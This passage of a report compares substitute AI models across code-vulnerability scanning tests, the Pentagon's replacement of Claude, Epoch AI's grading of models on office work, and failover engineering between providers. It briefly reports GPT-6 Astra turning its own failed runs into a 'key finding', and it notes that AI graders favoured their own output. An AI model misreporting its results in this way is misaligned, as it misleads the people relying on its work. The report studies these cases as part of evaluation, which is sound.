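The models had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 33%. Three of them reported the flaw whether or not the code had it, so a programmer would have learned nothing from their verdicts alone. Their explanations were more useful, since in the first test these models described the actual mistake. But when the mistake had been fixed, they argued that an attacker could get past the new check, usually because they misunderstood how the program stores a number.

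Fort accepts that AISLE's prompt probably encouraged the models to look for flaws. The internet company Cloudflare similarly writes that a model asked to find bugs will find them "whether the code has any or not", though it considers Mythos Preview a clear improvement.

All 36 runs use one function, and its repaired version is an unusually hard case because it still looks so much like the flawed one. The models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs on the repaired code, but that isn't strong evidence either, since a model that flags repaired code half the time would have the same result one time in eight.

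Pairs like this are still among the most useful test cases a team can have. Most teams already have some, because every flaw they have fixed gives them a version of the code from before the fix and one from after.

### False alarms in a large program

Even a modest rate of false alarms is costly when real flaws are rare. In an invented example, a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are flawed. A model finds all 10 and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

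$$0.20 \times 9{,}990 = 1{,}998 \text{ false alarms}, \qquad \frac{10}{10 + 1{,}998} \approx 0.5\%$$

About one report in 200 describes a real flaw. If a programmer needs half an hour to read each report, reading them all takes about 1,000 hours, or half a year of one person's work.

The share of reports that are real is called precision. It depends on how common flaws are, as well as on the model. If b is the share of functions that are flawed, s the model's sensitivity and f the share of harmless functions that it flags, then

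$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f(1-b)}$$

The model in the example would have a precision of 83% on a test with equal numbers of flawed and harmless functions, but its precision falls to 0.5% in the large program, even with the same error rates.

A false alarm rate of 20% is realistic, and not only for small models. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested on single functions wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones. The paper argues for its own specialised model, which wrongly flagged 9.7% and had a precision of 90.4%. In the invented program, that model would still raise about 970 false alarms, and its precision would drop below 1%. A model that finds all 10 flaws could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,990 harmless functions if half of its reports are to be real.

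No model in these tests comes close to that by reading alone, so the search needs a second stage that discards false alarms. If that stage removes 99% of them and keeps nine of the ten real flaws, the programmer has 29 reports to read instead of about 2,000.

For some flaws, the second stage can be a program. Memory errors tend to make software misbehave in ways that a standard tool can detect while the software runs. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic sent 112 bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and that all of them were real. The tool helps less with flaws that cause no such misbehaviour, such as a website showing a customer someone else's invoice.

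### The whole file and a general instruction

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, repeated the search for both flaws with less help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) covers three frontier models of the time and two models that the company counts as open-source, with eight runs per model on each flaw. In one experiment, Semgrep gave each model the whole file and a general instruction to find the vulnerability. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding. In a second experiment, Semgrep gave the models only the flawed function.

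The table counts runs in which the model's main finding was the right flaw, at least in outline. It omits DeepSeek R1 because Semgrep's own figures for it are inconsistent.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
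| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 or 8 of 8 |

Semgrep's standard for a fully correct finding was so strict that no model met it on the FreeBSD flaw, even when given the function. The zero for whole files therefore makes that flaw look harder than it was. Some misses were also close. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else. Even on the more generous count, the three frontier models succeeded in all 24 runs when given the function, but in only 2 of 24 when they had to search the file.

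This test can't show that small models fail where frontier models succeed, because the frontier models failed too. Mythos wasn't in it.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found much the same with a newer model. They gave three models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos, with tools for reading the code but no hints. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the right flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. None of the nine attempts at the OpenBSD flaw succeeded. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of Opus 4, from May 2025, so the Claude result is weak evidence about recent Claude models.

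Kimi K2 offers the most direct contrast with AISLE's results. It found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of AISLE's runs on the isolated function, but in none of David and Gervais's three attempts on the file. It missed the flaw there despite submitting 21 candidate flaws over the whole experiment, more than either of the other models.

### What isolating the code removed

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a security tester, points out that AISLE's OpenBSD prompt also helped the models by specifying which kind of arithmetic problem to consider. The review adds that Semgrep ran its models inside a coding agent with various tools.

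| Test | Code to search | Help in the instructions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE's first tests | One function | Its purpose and, for OpenBSD, the kind of error | None |
| Semgrep, whole file | One file | That it contains a flaw | A coding agent's |
| David and Gervais | One or two files | Types of flaw to look for in general | Reading and searching |
| Anthropic's search with Mythos | A project, one file per run | None | Running the program |

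The biggest change was in the size of the search. The OpenBSD file has 4,461 lines, and the flawed function takes up 179 of them, so a model given only the function has 4% of the text to read. It also has far fewer plausible wrong answers to consider. David and Gervais found that models usually failed by settling early on some other suspicious passage in the file and building a plausible case around it. Isolating the function removes most of those passages, and a hint about the kind of error removes most of the rest, so the model only has to confirm someone else's suspicion.

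The isolated test is therefore an upper limit on what a model would find when searching alone, as Fort himself says. An organisation can make the same mistake with other work. If the medical practice tested a substitute on summaries where a doctor had already picked out the alarming symptom, it would learn whether the model knows what the symptom means, but not whether the model would notice the symptom on page four of a patient's history.

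### AISLE's cheap scanner

Fort's reply is that nobody needs the model to do the narrowing, because the surrounding system can. Anthropic's search also narrowed the task, by ranking files and giving each copy of Mythos only one to start from. To test the idea, AISLE built a simple scanner, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. It treats each file in three stages:

1. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, covering what it does and where data from outside enters.
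2. In a second request, the model looks for flaws with the briefing in hand. The instructions include examples of common memory errors.
3. The model reviews each finding several times, with the ability to search the rest of the code for text, and makes a final decision.

The scanner never runs the program it examines. By default it uses GPT-5.4 nano, which was then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model.

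AISLE tried the scanner with six models on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, again three times each. The models reported the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and stayed quiet about it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of these models had also taken the earlier test on the isolated function, which allows a rough comparison:

| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the repaired version |
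|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, one request | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Whole file, with the scanner | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The models missed more and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect from a longer search followed by a sceptical review. Finding the flaw in a file of 1,653 lines two times out of three is a good result for such cheap models. However, AISLE had tuned the instructions for memory errors, which include this flaw. The last column counts only false reports of this flaw, and the scanner may have raised other false alarms in the same file.

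A team can make up for missed flaws by running a cheap model repeatedly. If one run finds a flaw with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs finds it is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Qwen3 32B found the FreeBSD flaw in one run of three. At that rate, if runs were independent, there would be an 87% chance of finding it at least once in five runs. Repetition also increases false alarms. Under the same assumption, a model that wrongly flags 20% of harmless functions in one run would flag 67% of them at least once in five. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile only if the second stage, which checks the flagged functions, is accurate and inexpensive.

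AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Staff examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed some of them when Fort wrote. One possible security flaw had apparently been in the code for 26 years. Model use for this work cost under $100, including a similar scan of OpenBSD and all the comparisons between models.

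The scan is the best evidence in AISLE's favour, since nobody had told the model where these bugs were. But it doesn't show how good the scanner is overall. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, and without a review of the hundreds below them, we don't know what share of those were real either. The number of flaws the scanner missed is also unknown, though Fort expects that it would miss many of the 15 that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He also doesn't report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. OpenBSD had already repaired it, but AISLE could have run the scanner on the old code, as it did for FreeBSD.

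### Firefox and curl

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the largest published use of Mythos. Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws by reading code, but gave up because of the false alarms. It later built a system in which the model writes and runs test cases, so that it can discard suspected flaws it can't reproduce. Mozilla first used Opus 4.6 in this system, then switched to Mythos Preview when it got access.

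Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs found with Mythos, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the total is over ten times as many as Mozilla found for Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. That comparison somewhat overstates Mythos's advantage, because Mozilla also improved and enlarged its system between the two releases. In April, Mozilla fixed 111 further bugs that it had found itself, about a third of them with other models in the same system. Mozilla didn't run an older or smaller model on the same code with the same budget, so it is uncertain how much Mythos itself contributed.

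Results from curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into phones, cars and servers, gave the opposite impression. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes a report he got from someone with access to Mythos Preview. The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's security team found that only one was a real flaw, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better, though he notes that the first tools had easier bugs to find.

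Curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that AISLE found six of them and Mythos Preview found one. This result is a poor guide to small models because AISLE's commercial system combines proprietary models with open ones that the firm has trained on its own expertise. The comparison was also unequal because an intermediary ran only one scan with Mythos. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that all 18 flaws were of medium or low severity, so curl offers little evidence about the most serious flaws.

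On another kind of flaw, a missing check that a user may see a particular record, Mythos did poorly. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used code with 144 known flaws of this kind:

| Model | Share of flaws found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% |
| GLM 5.2 (open) | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% |
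| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% |

Luna found more flaws than the flagship Sol at little more than a third of the cost per run. Mythos is harder to compare because it was available only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep graded it by a different method. The surrounding system matters a great deal here, since the share of flaws Sol found varied by a factor of 6.5 across three systems. The open model led Mythos by about three flaws, which could easily be chance.

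*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, reviews the public evidence and finds it unclear how much better Mythos is at discovering flaws on a fixed budget, because spending on the search rose at the same time. Epoch AI thinks the advantage lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Anthropic's figures fit this. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, assessed 1,752 reported flaws in free software that Mythos had rated as high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and agreed with the rating for 62.4%.

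### Commercial interests

AISLE sells a system for finding and repairing flaws, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier cited AISLE's tests when he called Mythos marketing hype, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that he advises the company. Anthropic sells access to its models and a scanning product, and it chose which of the flaws found by Mythos to describe. At the announcement, over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, so outsiders couldn't examine them. Semgrep recommends using conventional software to pick out suspicious code before a model reads it, which is close to what Semgrep sells.

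AISLE and Anthropic are more persuasive when they report evidence against their own interests. AISLE published its test on repaired code, in which most of the small models it tested did badly, along with the full transcripts. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### Testing the parts and the whole

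AISLE divides the work into choosing the code to examine, recognising a flaw, checking that it is real and repairing it. A team can test a small model on each part, though AISLE's first tests measured only how well models recognised flaws. Losses multiply across the parts, as they do over the steps of an agent's task. If the search selects code containing 60% of the flaws, the model recognises 90% of those and the check keeps 80% of what the model recognised, only 43% of the flaws reach a programmer.

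The evidence supports using a small model to recognise familiar mistakes in code that something else has selected. A small model can also make a cheap first pass over a whole program, as in the FreeBSD scan, if the team can check the results and uses other searches too. Subtle flaws like the one in OpenBSD still need a stronger model or a human expert. One answer from a small model isn't enough to confirm that a report is real, and the team should check by running the program where possible. None of these tests shows a small model doing the whole search as well as Mythos.

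A team that still has its incumbent can find out where its own substitute falls short:

1. Collect about forty flaws that the team has repaired, with the code from before and after each repair.
2. Give the substitute each function alone, in both versions, to measure sensitivity and specificity.
3. Give it the complete old program with a general instruction, and count the flaws it finds, the false alarms and the hours that staff spend on them.
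4. Put the substitute into one part of the incumbent's system at a time, leaving the incumbent to do the others, and see which change loses the most flaws.

The test should use flaws that became public after the models were trained, or that are still not public. Anthropic preferred to test Mythos on undiscovered flaws because a model may remember a known one.

The third step can also expose faults unrelated to security. GPT-5.4 nano found decades-old bugs in FreeBSD but couldn't reliably put its findings into the format that AISLE's software expected, so the firm had to write a lot of extra code to read them. A person grading the model's answers one function at a time would hardly have noticed the formatting problem.

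## The Pentagon and Epoch AI: expert users as judges

A team can often confirm a software flaw by running the program, but there is no such test for a summary of an intelligence report, so an organisation testing a substitute model for that task has to rely on people who know the work. In 2026 the US military asked some of its heaviest AI users to compare models when it decided to drop Anthropic's Claude. The research group Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own office.

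### Six months to remove Claude

The dispute was over terms of use. Anthropic did not allow the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February it refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to permit every lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, dates Hegseth's formal finding of a supply-chain risk to 3 March. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September.

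Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was considering asking the full court to review that decision.

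The Pentagon doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it met its September deadline. The first of these rulings came six days before that deadline, so a customer who waited for the courts would have had almost no time to test a substitute.

The replacements came from other leading developers. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that signed agreements on 1 May to put their AI on classified networks. Many people in the federal government thought Claude was more capable than its rivals, but those rivals were also frontier models and not clearly weaker. The case is therefore useful for its method, but it can't show how much a service loses by using a weaker model.

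### Twenty-five users in five commands

The trial began in early March, within days of Hegseth's first announcement. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* reports that the trial relied on 25 "power users" in five regional commands, who already used the department's AI tools heavily. They tested models including some from OpenAI and Google on a platform separate from the Maven Smart System, the digital mission control in which the military was using Claude for operations against Iran. The trial therefore would not have revealed faults in the connection to Maven.

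A senior official said that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that tailoring the prompts to each model helped improve the results. The official declined to share measurements or interim rankings, but said that the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. Some users had expected to prefer Anthropic's models, but they resisted the others less than the Pentagon had feared.

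The finding about prompts is plausible, since better instructions also helped an older Claude model in Microsoft's Java test. Without numbers, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much the prompts helped in this trial. Power users write better prompts than most people, so the trial may have shown what each model can do for skilled users. The Pentagon could reduce the difference between them and other users by giving everyone the 25 users' best prompts.

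The Star describes the trial's aim in two ways, as finding out which models the users favour and as finding out which are most effective at supporting operations. A user might favour a model because it answers quickly and writes clearly, without noticing that it leaves out one important detail in fifty. Even if the users favour the most effective model, a ranking wouldn't show whether that model reaches the minimum acceptable service.

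Preferences are still worth collecting, because people may avoid a tool they dislike. But with 25 users and two models, at least 18 users must prefer the same model for a majority that large to occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The official suggested that different models might suit different situations, but the trial was too small to show much about that. If each command had five users, even a unanimous choice within one command would happen by chance one time in sixteen.

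So few users are also unlikely to discover rare failures. Suppose each of them puts 40 real questions to a model that makes a dangerous mistake on one question in a thousand. The chance that none of the 25 encounters such a mistake is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If they recognise only half of the dangerous mistakes they see, the chance that nobody notices any rises to about 61%. More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform. If each asked this model one question, it would make about 1,300 dangerous mistakes.

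The appeals court majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. A trial can measure part of that risk by counting how often each model refuses a legitimate request, as Verint did with "I don't know" replies. If the Pentagon dropped Claude because of refusals, it should have set a limit on them for the replacements too.

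### Three estimates of how long replacement takes

Published estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude range from minutes to 18 months because they describe different parts of the job. The estimate of minutes comes from Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and the 18-month estimate comes from Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

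| Time | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Scientific American | Putting another model on a classified network |
| 180 days | The Pentagon's order | Removing Claude |
| Up to 18 months | Pentagon users | Reworking tools and connections, and certifying the systems again |

All three could be right. In that case, some systems that depended on Claude might have no approved replacement until September 2027, a year after the removal deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

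Organisations that already use several suppliers may find the change easier. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, report that the arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed would still have to test the other suppliers' models on Claude's share of the work.

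### Users know the incumbent's faults

Lauren Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on machines), expects a slightly higher risk of it early in the switch from Claude to a new model. Claude's users have learned by trial and error which prompts work badly and which answers need a second look. They may keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the different mistakes the new model makes.

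This matters particularly for the Pentagon because, as Kahn describes it, Claude mostly summarised information and couldn't launch a weapon. A person read the summary before anyone acted, so the mistakes that counted were those that the person didn't catch. If a model gets a share e of its answers wrong and its users catch a share c of those errors, the share that gets through is

$$u = e(1-c)$$

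In an invented example, a team of analysts uses a model to summarise 1,000 reports, and the model makes serious errors that could change a decision.

| | Wrong summaries | Caught by the analysts | Errors that remain | Minutes per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 40 | 80% | 8 | 6 |
| Substitute, first week | 60 | 50% | 30 | 7 |
| Substitute, after practice | 60 | 80% | 12 | 9 |
| No model | – | – | 15 | 25 |

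A test of the models alone would show error rates of 4% and 6%, a difference the organisation might accept. But in the first week, the analysts let through nearly four times as many errors as before, and twice as many as they would make with no model. After practice, they catch as many of the substitute's errors as they did of the incumbent's, but each summary takes them longer.

Even a substitute as accurate as Claude could give the Pentagon worse results for a while. If it got 40 summaries wrong and the analysts caught half of those, 20 errors would remain instead of eight.

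The same unfamiliarity distorts users' judgment of a model during a trial. It can seem better than it is because they overlook some of its mistakes, or worse because they give it prompts that suited the old model. These effects may not cancel out, and users can't easily tell which is larger.

Kahn thinks power users are most exposed to the change because they built the most customised workflows around Claude. This makes them good judges of what heavy users would lose, but they poorly represent people who use the model twice a week and have never learned its weaknesses.

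### Epoch AI judges models as it would judge staff

Epoch AI's tests have a written standard, which the Pentagon's trial apparently lacked. The tests grew out of an informal attempt by Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho to hand three of his own tasks to AI, described in the organization's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho asked whether each result was good enough that he would use it in practice, and none was. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from data he supplied, and he gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The article still contained so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

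In October, Epoch AI published a larger test of six models on 11 tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of experiments. Each model got about the same background information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The graders used a list of qualities Epoch AI expects from staff, and a score of 100% meant the organisation could safely automate the task.

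The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A follow-up in November tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

An average of 82% doesn't mean that a model can do 82% of an employee's job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a model may satisfy the easy items on the list and fail the ones that matter. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which would have made the conclusion wrong even if the rest of the experiment had been flawless.

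Epoch AI's choice of tasks also makes the overall result look somewhat harsher. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it, however many other tasks they have taken over. An organisation evaluating a substitute should keep the easy tasks, because it needs to know whether the weaker model can still do them.

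Mantell and Stewart report that in the October test the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open models, which were weaker, struggled even with these. Open models are the only kind an organisation can run on its own machines.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. If Epoch AI had relied on its index to choose a substitute for Fable 5.2, it would have expected no loss, but the quality of its work might have fallen by 17 points.

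Models with similar totals often have different strengths. For the previous generation, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a total of 166 and Fable 5.1 a total of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. That difference would matter more to a research office that builds data tools than to a mathematics department.

Another test of professional work puts the newer models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it did badly at software engineering. Both results can be correct, because a model that suits Epoch AI's work may be the wrong choice for a law firm.

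The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If it came from 11 tasks, as in the October test, and the difference between the models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 30 points.

Grading by an AI model is faster than grading by experts, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. On open-ended tasks like these, an organisation would therefore have to check an AI grader closely against people, as Verint did, before using its grades to choose a substitute.

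### The verdict changes with the standard

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an employee, in Epoch AI's analysis of a data centre. If Epoch AI would hire contractors after losing its usual model, a substitute that works as well as a contractor would be good enough for this task. The employee standard is safer if the analysis has to be released without further checking.

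The choice of pass mark can also change how far apart two models appear. Suppose experts score the quality of each piece of work out of 100. The stronger model's scores average 70 and the weaker one's 65, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Pass mark | Stronger model passes | Weaker model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 93% |
| 65 | 69% | 50% |
| 80 | 16% | 7% |

The two models are five points apart in quality whatever the pass mark. With a lenient mark, both look reliable, although the weaker one fails about three times as often. With a moderate mark, their pass rates differ by 19 percentage points. With a strict mark, the stronger model passes more than twice as often, but neither is dependable.

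Published tests use standards across this whole range. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study reported by Fortune (2026), work only had to be "minimally sufficient" to pass. AI passed on many workplace tasks but did worse on those that needed several steps, creativity or precision.

OpenAI's GDPval sets a higher standard by comparing AI models' work with that of experienced professionals. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* says that other experts judged the results without knowing which came from an AI model, spending about an hour on each question. At first, the experts narrowly preferred the human work. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals on this test, but Ho still couldn't use what the models produced for him.

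A stricter test is whether a paying client would accept a whole freelance project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on its Remote Labor Index, in which people compare each project with a paid professional's work. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Many customers had to choose between these models in June. Switching from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have cut the number of acceptable projects by nearly half, although the two models were only 2.5 points apart on Mercor's law, banking and consulting tasks.

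None of these ready-made standards quite fits a critical task. An organisation needs to know what its service requires while the stronger model is unavailable. That may be less than it expects of an employee but more than a client would require of a logo.

### A better trial with the same 25 people

People who aren't taking part in the trial should write down the minimum acceptable performance before it starts. For the invented team of analysts, the standard might allow at most 15 serious errors in 1,000 summaries and ten minutes per summary. The substitute would fail in its first week, when 30 errors remain, but pass after practice. Working without a model would meet the error limit but take 25 minutes per summary, so the team couldn't fall back on that for the full workload.

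The users shouldn't know which model they are judging. The platform can label the models A and B, make them look the same and present them in random order. Regular users may still recognise Claude by its style, so each user should guess at the end which model was which. If 18 or more of the 25 guess correctly, users could probably tell the models apart. Users who don't know which model they are using also can't tailor their prompts to it, but someone else can write the best instructions for each model beforehand and have the platform add them without showing them to users.

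Planted errors would measure what the users overlook. The organisers take old cases with known answers and insert into some of the summaries mistakes that each model made in earlier tests. If each of 25 users sees four planted errors per model, there are 100 for each model. The margin of error is then about eight points for a catch rate of 80% and about ten for a rate of 50%, or somewhat more because some users are more careful than others. That would be enough to detect a drop like the one in the example, but not to find rare failures. The organisers should spread the planted errors thinly, since people who find one on every page will check more carefully than they do at work.

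The evaluation should mainly measure the quality of the person's final decision and the time it took. Epoch AI gave its models no human help, which is the right way to test whether a task can run without people, but it would give the wrong answer for a service in which an employee corrects every draft. If Ho had rewritten Claude's article and published it, a grader who saw only the final version would have been judging Ho's work. A record of the hours he spent on it would have shown how much work Claude's draft needed.

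Some users should do the same cases with no model, because a substitute that leaves them slower and less accurate than working alone is worse than no model. The trial should also repeat the measurements after two or three weeks of practice. An organisation that expects to lose its model for only a few days should judge the substitute by its first-week results, or have staff practise with the substitute while the usual model is still available.

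To find rare failures, the organisers can run thousands of old cases through both models without involving the users. Experts then read the cases where the answers differ in substance, plus a sample of the rest to catch mistakes both models make. If each comparison takes an hour, as in GDPval, 25 people could examine 200 cases in one working day.

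## Switching to the substitute while the service runs

In a trial, each model usually works through a case from start to finish, but in a real outage the substitute takes over cases the incumbent has half finished. This happens just when the failed provider's other customers are also looking for a replacement. A model that passed every offline test can fail then, often because of the software around it.

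Suppose the medical practice's model also chats with patients and books their scans, and its provider fails mid-morning. One patient has already described her chest pain, but the substitute receives only her last message, in which she asks whether Thursday is possible. For another patient, the incumbent sent a booking but lost the connection before the confirmation arrived, so the substitute books a second scan. Providers use different formats for the commands a model sends to other software, so the booking system may reject the substitute's commands. The substitute's provider also limits how many requests a customer can send per minute, and the practice has never needed to send more than two.

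A better model can't solve most of these problems. Even the strongest model can't determine whether the first booking went through unless it can look it up. The practice can give each booking a unique number and send it with every attempt, so that the booking system ignores repeats.

### Changing models in mid-conversation

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) measured how much of a conversation carries over after a switch. They used 150 artificial conversations in which the user first states a fact, such as a codename or the date a warranty expires. Several unrelated exchanges follow. When the last message asks for the fact, a program simulates a failure of the first provider. A gateway, software that passes requests to different providers, then sends the question to a second one. Pandey and Singh ran the full set five times, with 100 conversations at a time, for a total of 750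 switches.

The second model recalled none of the 750 facts when the gateway forwarded only the last message, and 744 (99.2%) when it forwarded the whole conversation. In the other six cases, the model left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

The zero was inevitable, because nobody could answer the question without the earlier messages. It is unclear how many real gateways discard those messages. Pandey and Singh call discarding them the industry standard, but they write that LiteLLM, a popular gateway, resends the identical request, which in the usual format contains the whole conversation. Their employer, Metriqual, has a competing product that keeps the history. An organisation should check what its own software sends, especially if the provider stores the conversations, because they may become unavailable along with the model.

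The 99.2% figure is less precise than the published interval of 98.3% to 99.6% suggests. That interval treats all 750 switches as independent, although they come from the same 150 conversations. A single run gives an interval of 96.3% to 99.9%, which is probably fairer.

The first model was GPT-4o mini and the second was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at repeating a fact, so the advice to forward the history should still hold. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the stronger of the two, so the test doesn't show how well a weaker substitute handles a long history written by another model. Pandey and Singh also didn't test tools, answers that break off halfway or a second failure in the same conversation. An organisation could test these by interrupting old cases at random points, having the substitute finish them and scoring the final result.

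### Too many requests at once

Two of Pandey and Singh's prototypes broke down under load. One worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100 it recalled only about 28% of the facts. The software kept every conversation's history in one store, and parallel requests overwrote each other, so the second model received pieces of other people's conversations. At the medical practice, this fault could put one patient's symptoms in another's referral, and a test with five users would probably not have revealed it.

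The other prototype used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the fallback, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests per minute. When 100 conversations switched at once, Google accepted a few requests and refused the rest. The software waited exactly two seconds, then resent every refused request, which for 100 conversations can mean up to 3,000 requests a minute. The refusals continued until the gateway crashed, a failure engineers call a retry storm.

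The usual remedy is to wait about twice as long after each refusal and add a random fraction of a second, so that the requests spread out. After the first refusal a = 0, after the second a = 1, and so on. The wait in seconds is

$$t = \min(30,\; 2^a + u)$$

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The first five waits are therefore roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds.

Pandey and Singh credit this change with solving the problem, but for the final runs they had also replaced Gemini with Claude, because the free plan was too small. Without that switch, the longer waits would probably not have been enough. At 15 requests per minute, answering 100 conversations takes nearly seven minutes, while five retries are over in little more than half a minute, so most users would have received no answer. Waiting longer keeps the software from making a shortage worse, but the organisation still needs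 a request limit from the substitute's provider that covers its busiest hour, and it needs to test the substitute at that load.

### A small model left on its own

Some services already use a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a large one takes over if the answer looks doubtful. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to a cascade when the large model is unavailable. It compared five routing policies, or rules for deciding which model to call, on 1,319 school mathematics questions. The two models were Qwen models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, both very small.

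| Range across the five policies | Normal | Large model unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.58–0.72 | 0.58–0.66 |
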